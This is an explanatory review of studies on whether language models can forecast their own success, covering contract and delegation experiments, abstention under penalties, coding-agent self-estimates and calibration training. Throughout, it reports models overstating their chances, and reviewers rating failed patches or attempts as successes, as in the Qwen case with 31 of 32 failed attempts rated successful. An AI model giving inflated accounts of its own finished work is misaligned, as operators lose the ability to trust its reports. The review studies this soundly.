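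Such a weak signal helps only when the odds are close to even. Suppose a model accepts contracts at those rates and can solve 80 out of 100. It accepts 48 solvable contracts and 8 unsolvable ones, for a profit of 40 dollars, but it would have made 60 dollars by accepting all 100. In the simulations, too, models did better than chance only within a fairly narrow range of success rates.

### When an error changes the decision

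If the true chance of success is $q$, accepting a contract earns $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ dollars on average, so it is worth accepting if $q$ is above 50%. An error in estimating $q$ changes the decision only if the estimate and $q$ are on opposite sides of 50%.

| True chance | Stated chance | Decision | Average result | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | Accept | Lose 20 cents | 20 cents |
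| 60% | 90% | Accept | Gain 20 cents | None |
| 70% | 40% | Decline | Zero | 40 cents |
| 48% | 52% | Accept | Lose 4 cents | 4 cents |

The top three rows each show an error of 30 points. A model that made any one of these errors on every task would have an ECE of 0.30, but the cost would range from nothing to 40 cents per task, depending on the error.

The stakes determine which errors matter. If a failure costs $\lambda$ dollars and a success still earns one, a contract is worth accepting when

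$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of four dollars, the cut-off is 80%. Stating 90% when the true chance is 60% was harmless at a penalty of one dollar, but it now leads the model to accept a contract that loses a dollar on average. The model's ECE is the same in both cases because the formula for ECE does not include the stakes.

### Nine contracts in a row

For the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all their models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They offered each model nine contracts in turn, again worth a dollar for success and minus a dollar for failure. Each contract could be solvable or unsolvable, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns, and every model went through one sequence of tasks for each pattern. At every position, exactly half of the contracts were solvable regardless of what had come before. Accepting everything or declining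 everything would therefore earn nothing on average. (Two models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so they replaced any task that did not fit those models' own results.)

For each contract, the model gave its estimated chance of success and its decision to accept or decline in a single reply. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was then told whether the code had passed. Earlier contracts, submissions and results remained in its context, along with the running profit. The model was instructed to treat any failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and to be more careful afterwards.

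Because the researchers already knew which tasks the models could solve, they could also score the estimates on declined contracts. But the method left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed, so every contract was solvable by either all the models or none of them. A model could therefore do well by judging how hard a task was in general, without assessing its own strengths.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective with experience. By the fifth contract it accepted about half of what it was offered, the share a perfect forecaster would accept. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve and its average stated chance of success fell only somewhat. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its acceptance rate and stated chances hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero.

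A model that accepts every contract makes no use of its ability to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, so it can earn more without improving that ability. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of success to 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.65 whichever contracts it accepts. If it accepts them all, it earns nothing. If it accepts only those it gave a 90% chance, it takes 55% of the contracts and earns an average of 15 cents per offer. Declining 45% of the contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the model needs some discrimination to earn more by declining contracts.

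The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of the Sonnet models, although it belongs to a larger model class. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. No model's average estimate fell to the true figure of 50%.

### Lower confidence or more caution

Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated chances of success did, which Barkan and colleagues take as a sign of risk aversion. In an earlier abstract of the paper, *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), they wrote that the Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 had improved by becoming more risk-averse. In the later version, they emphasize reduced overconfidence more and argue that a small drop in confidence has a large effect on a model that is already cautious.

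To test whether the choices were rational given the stated chances, they grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time. In each group they looked for the cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. The researchers then worked out how much each model appeared to value money. At a wealth of $w$ dollars, a model whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off $p$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so the value $u$ that it places on its wealth satisfies

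$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

This can be rearranged to compare the value of the next dollar with that of the last one:

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bigl[u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr]$$

The next dollar is worth as much as the last with a cut-off of 50%, but only a quarter as much with a cut-off of 80%. The models were risk averse at every level of wealth.

Barkan and colleagues treat every model's preference for more money over less as evidence of rationality. The rearranged equation guarantees this result, because for any cut-off strictly between 0 and 100%, the next dollar has a positive value if the last one did. The real finding is that models kept to a cut-off, and it is informative only for models that declined a fair number of contracts. If a model accepts 95% of its offers, a cut-off of zero will match 95% of its decisions.

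A model could also have a high cut-off without disliking risk. If it usually succeeded on only about half the tasks it rated at 80%, it could make the same choices by adjusting its own estimates downward. The instruction to decline any contract a model was not confident about probably contributed too. The choices alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Barkan and colleagues regard the close match between estimates and choices as evidence that models report their confidence faithfully. The reply format is another reason for caution, because each model wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, and the estimate may have shaped the choice. For example, a model that has just written 30% is unlikely to then accept the contract.

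### Inferring confidence from choices alone

An experimenter can avoid this problem by not asking for an estimate. Animals can't state probabilities, so researchers can instead let them skip a trial when they are unsure. Ackerman (2025) adapted this idea for language models in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is lower than the teammate's accuracy.

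Ackerman compared the choices with whether the model had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, after adjusting for visible features such as topic and length. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded about 0.3. Where token probabilities were available, the choices correlated more strongly with the model's uncertainty in the earlier test, at almost 0.5 for the best model. Misleading cues also influenced the choices. Several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those questions.

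Only Claude Sonnet 3.5, the same version that learned to decline contracts, raised its team's score above what the better partner would have scored alone. The gain was 5.4 points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 points on short factual questions.

A model's choice reflects both how confident it is and how confident it needs to be before it will answer. Ackerman tried to separate the two in an interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, in which models could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. Grok 3 delegated too often given the teammate's skill, but its choices still tracked what it knew on all four question sets. GPT-4.1 delegated too rarely, much as it accepted too many contracts. The same general pattern appeared when there was no teammate and models could pass on a question, so misjudging the teammate does not explain it.

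An experimenter can also infer a probability from a model's choices by varying the penalty for failure. Suppose a contract pays one dollar for success, and a model accepts it at any penalty up to four dollars but declines it at anything higher. The model is acting as if its chance of success were 80%, the break-even chance at a four-dollar penalty. One could then compute an ECE from these implied probabilities without asking the model for a number. This works only if the model's choices depend on the penalty.

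Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models' decisions to answer or abstain hardly follow their stated confidence. They gave ten models maths, science and expert-level questions. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and at 100 only if it is 99% sure. The models rarely abstained at any penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed.

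GPT-5-nano's choices diverged widely from its stated confidence on graduate-level science questions. At penalties of 10 and above, its stated confidence averaged 67.5%, so it should almost always have abstained. Its decisions matched its stated confidence 0.5% of the time. It would have scored zero if it had acted on its stated confidence, but it scored -0.27, on a scale where each wrong answer loses between 0.9 and 1 point.

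Ignoring stated confidence sometimes helped. On school maths problems, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, but it was right considerably more often, so its willingness to answer was a better guide to its ability. At high penalties, it would have done very slightly worse by following its stated confidence, because it would have abstained on problems it could solve.

### What could reconcile the findings

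At low penalties, the models' choices in Wang and colleagues' study fit their stated confidence. This is weak evidence that the models used their confidence to decide whether to answer, because a model that always answers and usually states 85% or more will look consistent at any penalty up to five, where the cut-off is 83%. The mismatch appeared at penalties of 10 and above. Barkan and colleagues kept the penalty at one dollar, so they could not have found it.

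Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes the same and tested whether a model treats a task marked 90% differently from one marked 40%, whereas Wang and colleagues tested whether it treats a task marked 90% differently when the stakes change. A model that accepts every task marked above 70% and ignores the penalty would pass the first test perfectly and fail the second.

Some models do adjust when the incentive takes another form. Nearly all of the models Ackerman tested delegated more often when their teammate was stronger. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage, and abstention rose with that percentage. Perhaps models can follow a stated cut-off but do not work one out from a penalty. GPT-4o followed the instruction only loosely, though. When its confidence,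 measured by rescaled token probabilities, was 80%, it already abstained about half the time at an instructed cut-off of 46%.

Wording makes a large difference too. When Kumaran and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", it abstained on 57% of the questions. Wang and colleagues asked for the model's "best answer" and a confidence level, and included abstention as an option in the scoring rule. This wording may have encouraged models to answer. They also told models to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this changed little.

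Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was especially sensitive to wording. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the instructed cut-off reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a cut-off of 100%. Because they selected the prompt this way, the results show that the model can respond to a cut-off, but not that it normally would.

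They also changed Gemma's activations, using the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Pushing the activations from the low end to the high end cut abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the researchers had chosen the questions by how much more probable the model's best answer was than the option to abstain. The intervention may therefore have affected the model's inclination to abstain as well as its confidence.

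Stated confidence and choices could also both depend on something that has little to do with correctness. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, eight models answered questions and rated their confidence with no indication that they could later abstain. They were then given each answer again and decided whether to give it to a user. On average, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.16 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting whether the answer was correct.

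That gap would arise even if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model keeps every answer it rates above 70%, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, however often the answers are wrong. For the models without extended reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly expresses a readiness to stand by an answer.

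If advance estimates work in the same way, a model's choices on contracts could closely match its stated chances of success even if both predicted success poorly. However, Kumaran's ratings came after the answer, so the result may not apply to estimates made beforehand. The studies also used different models and prompts. A cleaner comparison would offer the same contracts to the same models at several penalties, and tell the models the break-even chance of success in only half of the trials.

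### Solving the task before predicting

The main threat to both experiments is that a reasoning model may solve a short task in its hidden steps before it gives an estimate. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero. In the first experiment, they also required the model to reply with only a percentage, so it could not work through the task in its reply.

A model offered a contract would do best to solve the task before deciding whether to accept. There was no charge for reasoning, but a failure cost a dollar, so a model allowed to reason could write the function, check it and accept only if the code looked right. Its profits would probably rise, but they would no longer be a test of whether it could predict its success before doing the work.

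Because reasoning was switched off, the results describe reasoning models without much of their ability. The first experiment may also make some of them look more overconfident than they are, because its prompt asked about "a single attempt" without mentioning that the model would have to answer without reasoning. A model might reasonably have estimated its chances with reasoning included. For the contracts, the researchers fixed this by specifying a single attempt with no written working.

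Ackerman faced a similar problem in the Delegate Game, because a model might start working out the answer while deciding whether to delegate. In one variation, the model produced only a single token, for either "answer" or "delegate", and some models still succeeded. Those models could not have written out their reasoning first, but they could have worked on the answer internally before producing the token.

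Longer tasks offer a better safeguard. Barkan and colleagues used them in a third experiment, in which models with reasoning switched on repaired software over many steps. Even with reasoning switched off, short tasks may become less suitable if models learn to solve more of them without writing out steps.

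## Coding agents asked for their chances before, during and after the work

A coding agent may need dozens of commands to repair a bug in a large program, so an experimenter can ask about its chances of success before, during and after the work and see whether the estimates improve. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 this way on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average solution alters 107 lines across about four files.

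### What the estimating agent could see

Kaddour and colleagues had one agent attempt each task and asked a second agent, built on the same model, how likely the attempt was to succeed. The second agent could read files, search the code and look through its history, but could not change anything or run code.

For the advance estimate, the estimating agent had only the task description and the original code. For the estimates during the work, it saw the first agent's steps up to a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The researchers could pick these points because the runs were already complete, but nobody watching a live run knows when it is halfway. For the estimate after the work, the estimating agent saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code) and could explore the code with the patch applied. In another version of this review, the researchers prompted it to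 look for bugs before giving a number.

The reviewer could not run the project's tests, so its estimates reflect only what a model can tell from reading. A model might also favour its own patches, so the researchers ran a small check on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's patches 91%. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism does not explain the overconfidence.

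### Estimates before and after the work

GPT solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 22% and Claude 27%. After reading the finished patches, the reviewers estimated the chances of success at 73%, 77% and 61% on average, respectively. Most of the other mean estimates in the table are the success rate plus the published overconfidence.

| Model | When asked | Mean estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
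|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
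| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

For all three models, the advance estimates had a higher AUROC than the ordinary reviews. This is surprising because the reviewer had all the information the forecaster had, plus the patch. A reviewer that judged only the task should have done as well as the forecaster, and one that made any good use of the patch should have done better. The forecaster also had to allow for luck in an attempt that had not happened yet, while the reviewer could see the patch that the attempt produced.

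However, the differences are small, and Kaddour and colleagues found none statistically significant. They call the agreement between the three models suggestive, but if there were no real difference, the advance estimate would still do better for all three about one time in eight. Judging by the width of the intervals, it would take roughly 450 tasks to confirm a gap as large as Claude's and nearly 2,000 to confirm one as large as GPT's, assuming that the errors in the two AUROCs are unrelated.

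The ICLR 2026 conference website has two versions of the abstract. In one, Kaddour and colleagues state without qualification that advance estimates discriminate better. In the other, they say only that advance estimates tend to discriminate better and that the differences are "not always significant", which is closer to the results but still too strong.

### Why a finished patch might mislead

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch anchors the reviewer, which then judges whether the code looks reasonable instead of considering how hard the task is. In their example, the task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent's advance estimate was 45%, and it explained that the biggest risk was having to know, without a reference, the exact identifier used by Chromium, the underlying browser engine. After reading the patch, the reviewer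 wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

One chosen example can't show how common this is. If seeing a patch generally made the reviewer more confident, the average estimate should have risen after the work. It rose by about three points for GPT but fell by three for Claude and by 22 for Gemini. Anchoring could still reduce the AUROC without raising the average, since good and bad patches may look equally plausible to a reader. Gemini's results are little evidence on this question because its advance estimates averaged 99%. It gave nearly every task the same number, so its estimates barely distinguished successes from failures even before the work.

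### Doubt in the middle of a run

Confidence fell as the work went on. Each cell gives the results a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through:

| Model | Mean estimate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.32, 0.32, 0.19 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.65, 0.58, 0.54 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.31, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

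GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 because its estimates dropped on successful and failed runs alike. Its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling the two apart. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on runs that went on to succeed (46 points) than on runs that failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes this could be chance.

Most of this doubt disappeared once the patch was complete. Claude's average estimate rose from 17% three quarters of the way through to 61% at the end, and GPT's rose from 47% to 73%. Well-calibrated estimates would have had the same average at every stage, because the runs and their success rate were the same. The estimates probably rose because the agent was reading a finished patch, which doesn't show the errors and dead ends that can fill an unfinished run. The wording may also have contributed, since the prompt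 for unfinished runs asked the agent to consider whether there were signs of confusion.

### Bug-finding prompts and rescaling

In this study, ECE was mostly close to the average overconfidence. For the advance estimates, the two were within 0.01 for all three models. The gap was widest for Gemini's bug-finding reviews, where overconfidence was 0.40 and ECE was 0.53. Even there, estimates that were too low contributed only about 0.065 of the ECE, half the difference between the two figures.

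Lowering the estimates was therefore enough to lower the ECE. The prompt to look for bugs cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but it did not make GPT better at telling good patches from bad ones. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on patches that passed and by 12 on patches that failed, and its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55.

The prompt seems to have helped the other two models more. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on patches that passed and 16 on patches that failed, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. Their AUROCs rose by 0.09 and 0.06, but neither increase was significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.18). One patch that failed, from the online book catalogue Open Library, added a missing field to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of passing. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the code would still leave the field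 out of the output, and gave it 25%.

Looking for bugs also lengthened the average review from 12.7 steps to 23.4 and raised its cost from $0.23 to $0.52. Some of the gain for Claude and Gemini may come from this extra reading rather than from the intended change of attitude.

For GPT, simple arithmetic did much better than the bug-finding prompt. Kaddour and colleagues applied *Platt scaling* to the ordinary review estimates, which brought the ECE down to 0.01. This method passes each original estimate $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

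$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The number $a$ sets how strongly the new estimate depends on the old one, and $b$ moves all the new estimates up or down. One chooses the values of $a$ and $b$ that best fit a set of known outcomes. If $a$ is positive, the new estimates stay in the same order as the old ones, so the AUROC stays at 0.58.

The ECE of 0.01 is hard to interpret because Kaddour and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the curve to the same 100 tasks they scored it on. If they did, a low ECE was almost guaranteed, because fitting makes the average new estimate equal the success rate on those tasks. When the original estimates carry little information, fitting also tends to flatten the curve, so every new estimate ends up near 35%. On 100 fresh tasks, even a perfectly calibrated constant estimate would have an expected ECE of about 0.04. The reported figure therefore probably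 comes from fitting and scoring on the same tasks, or from cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on some tasks and scores on the others.

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used cross-validation when they rescaled the confidence of eight newer models on simulated household tasks. ECE fell for every model and every type of judgement. It fell furthest, to 0.0003, when Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its latest action had made progress. In that case, all the rescaled estimates were in a single bin and the original ones had an AUROC of only 0.53, so estimates that carry almost no information can still have an almost perfect ECE on held-out tasks.

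A bug-finding prompt has an advantage for someone starting on an unfamiliar project because, unlike rescaling, it doesn't need graded results from earlier tasks. Another option is to train agents to forecast, as in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026).

Choosing a method by its ECE can also mean choosing one that is worse at separating successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues combined each task's advance estimate with the one from the ordinary review. For GPT, taking the higher of the two gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method they tried. It also gave an ECE of 0.44, the worst of the combined methods and worse than either estimate alone. Taking the lower gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. Claude showed the same pattern, but Gemini did not. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC are again uncertain. If they are real, an operator with past results would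 do better to take the higher estimate and use those results to rescale it.

### Agents that estimate their own progress

In the third experiment of *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of software repairs, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. The agent doing the work estimated its own chance of completing the repair after every call and again after submitting its work. The first estimate came after one call, so the experiment has no estimate from before the work began.

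The researchers tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and later fell below its starting value. They quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which separated the successes from the failures, but their confidence on the tasks they failed slowly caught up. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the lost AUROC when they reflected on their submitted work.

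The OpenAI models did better on this measure. All except GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning became better at telling successes from failures as they worked. The AUROC was significantly higher after submission than at the first step for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. Reasoning models did no better overall than the others.

This evidence is firmer than Kaddour and colleagues' because it covers five times as many tasks, and it suggests that seeing the work helps some models. The two studies also found opposite trends in Claude's confidence, which fell during the work in one and rose in the other. They used different Claude models and also differed in who gave the estimates. Barkan and colleagues' agents could run code to check their progress, and their earlier estimates remained in the conversation, which may have made them less likely to lower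 their confidence. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer that had not seen the unfinished run before.

### Several estimates and many attempts

Both experiments gave an agent one attempt at each task, so each outcome depended partly on luck. Suvarna and colleagues reduced this noise in their October 2026 study of terminal tasks by running each task up to 32 times. If an agent solves a task half the time, the success rate measured over 32 attempts has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

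They also asked for five advance estimates per task and averaged them. Averaging smooths out random variation between replies, and it can produce values between the round numbers that models prefer. Unlike Kaddour and colleagues' forecasters, the models could not look at any files. The mean estimates in this table are the success rate plus the published overconfidence, in percentage points:

| Test | Model | Success rate | Mean estimate | Overconfidence |
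|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 86% | 13 |
| | Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 77% | 22 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 80% | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 62.3% | 77% | 15 |
| | Tmax-9B | 31.5% | 56% | 24 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6% | 63% | 41 |

Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. On TBLite, it was 16 points less overconfident than Qwen, but only about 3 of those points came from lower estimates. The other 13 came from solving more tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it was 17 points less overconfident, and about 7 of those points came from lower estimates.

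All three models gave lower estimates on the harder test, so the estimates partly reflected difficulty, but they fell slightly less than the success rates did. Suvarna and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC, and their published averages do not show how well the estimates separated one task from another within a test. Two of their examples suggest that this varied a lot. On a task called token-auth-websocket, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none, yet both models had estimated an 88% chance of success.

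On another task, mlflow-register, Qwen gave itself an 18% chance of success before starting and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts. When it later reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes. As in the qutebrowser case, its advance estimate was much closer to its actual success rate than its reviews were.

Reviews were still useful on average. Suvarna and colleagues had each model score the 32 Qwen attempts at every task and pick the best. On TBLite, an attempt picked at random passed 42.0% of the time. Qwen's own picks passed 54.2% of the time and GLM-5.2's passed 64.6%, while a perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. These reviewers could read the commands and their output, including any tests the agent had run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had only the patch and the code.

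An operator can also estimate an agent's chances without asking it. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) predicts success on a coding task from features of the task, the agent's underlying model and the software that runs the model. Such a predictor would be a good baseline for an agent's own forecasts, because it doesn't use anything the agent might know about itself.

### Models released since

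Newer models are still overconfident about finished coding work in most of the published tests. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) collected 900 attempts at the harder SWE-bench Verified tasks by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Of these attempts, 73% succeeded. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen-3.8 27B, judged the attempts from the record of each run. The ECEs here use bins with equal numbers of attempts.

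| Judge and method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, token probability | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, claim by claim | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3.8 27B, claim by claim | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

The token-probability method uses the probability that Qwen assigns to the text of the agent's final action. Its ECE was half that of asking GPT-5.6 Sol directly, but it could not tell successes from failures. King and colleagues explain that its estimates clustered around 69%, close to the success rate, and warn against relying on ECE alone.

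Their own method splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, estimates the probability of each from the record, and multiplies the results. Multiplying lowers the final estimate even when the evidence is good. For example, five claims at 95% each come to 77%. Part of the improvement in ECE may therefore come from generally lower estimates, which the bug-finding prompt also produced in GPT-5.2-Codex. With this method, Qwen's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.57 to 0.62, and from 0.50 to 0.67 on a test of business workflows, so the method can also help distinguish successes from failures.

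*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from scratch and then guess their score on hidden tests. A guessed score is different from a probability of success, but both can be too high. In preliminary experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average, and their guesses were only weakly related to their real scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high.

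Claude Opus 5 was the exception and usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. This may be partly because its average score was 96.8%, which left hardly any room to overestimate. When the task was to rebuild the programming language PHP, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%, respectively.

For late-2026 models, the household tasks in *EmbodiedMonitor* allow a comparison of confidence before and after the work. Yang and colleagues had each agent predict which of a task's requirements it would meet, and give the probability that this prediction was exactly right. After the task, the agent judged which requirements it had met and gave its confidence in that judgement. These are the AUROCs on 100 tasks:

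| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The AUROC rose for five models and fell for three, so neither stage had a consistent advantage. All the values are higher than those for the SWE-bench Pro tasks. The models are newer, but the tasks also ranged from waving a hand to chores with several goals, and tasks that differ so much in difficulty are easier to rank.

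Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested advance estimates on research mathematics. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained, and the model settled 9 of them. Its estimates averaged 61.7% and its success rate was 10.3%, a gap of 0.514, and the ECE was 0.513.

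The AUROC was 0.714, although this is based on nine successes, several of which used the same argument. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems that it had rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have got four solutions by following the estimates, compared with an average of fewer than two by choosing at random.

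## Training a reasoning model to give one estimate before thinking and one after

Most of the models in the experiments described so far were not trained to estimate their chances of success. Anthropic's P(IK) models were, but their estimates came from an extra output of the network instead of the written reply. CALIBER, a method that Finlay and colleagues at the AI company Cohere published in June 2026, trains a reasoning model to write two estimates in every reply, one before it thinks and one after it answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes higher-reward replies more likely.

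### What each estimate should match

A CALIBER reply contains an advance estimate, the reasoning, the answer and the after-the-fact confidence, in that order. Let $x$ be the problem, $z$ the reasoning, $a$ the answer, and $y$ the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two estimates are of different probabilities:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(y=1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(y=1 \mid x, z, a)$$

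The probability on the left covers every attempt the model might make at the problem, while the one on the right covers only the attempt it has made.

In training, the model attempts each problem $N = 32$ times. The target for the advance estimate is the share of those attempts that succeed, and the target for after-the-fact confidence is the outcome of the attempt itself:

$$t_{\text{before}} = \hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j \qquad\qquad t_{\text{after},i} = y_i$$

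If 24 of the 32 answers are right, the target for all 32 advance estimates is 75%. The target for the estimates made after thinking is 100% for the 24 right answers and 0% for the other eight.

Finlay and colleagues argue that using either target for the other estimate is a mistake, but that it is much worse to score the model's after-the-fact confidence against its success rate. If the model succeeds 75% of the time, the best confidence is then 75% for right and wrong answers alike, so training doesn't reward the model for detecting a mistake. If its advance estimate is instead scored against single outcomes, the best estimate is still 75%, because squared error is smallest at the average outcome, and the only drawback is that single outcomes are noisier.

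### The best possible scores at each stage

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on each task in one half of a test and a 40% chance on each task in the other half. A perfect advance forecaster states those chances. A perfect checker sees each finished answer and states 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. Both have an ECE of zero.

Forecaster B in the opening example faced tasks with the same success rates. The perfect advance forecaster is B with corrected labels, so it has a Brier score of 0.20 (the average of $0.8 \times 0.2$ and $0.4 \times 0.6$) and an AUROC of about 0.71. The perfect checker does much better on both:

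| Score | Perfect advance forecaster | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 1 |

No advance forecaster can do better on these tasks, because the remaining variation in outcomes depends on chance events during the attempt. AUROCs from the two stages are therefore not directly comparable. If a model's AUROC is 0.70 before its attempts and 0.75 afterwards, its first estimates are nearly as good as advance forecasts can be, but its later estimates are a mediocre check on the finished attempts.

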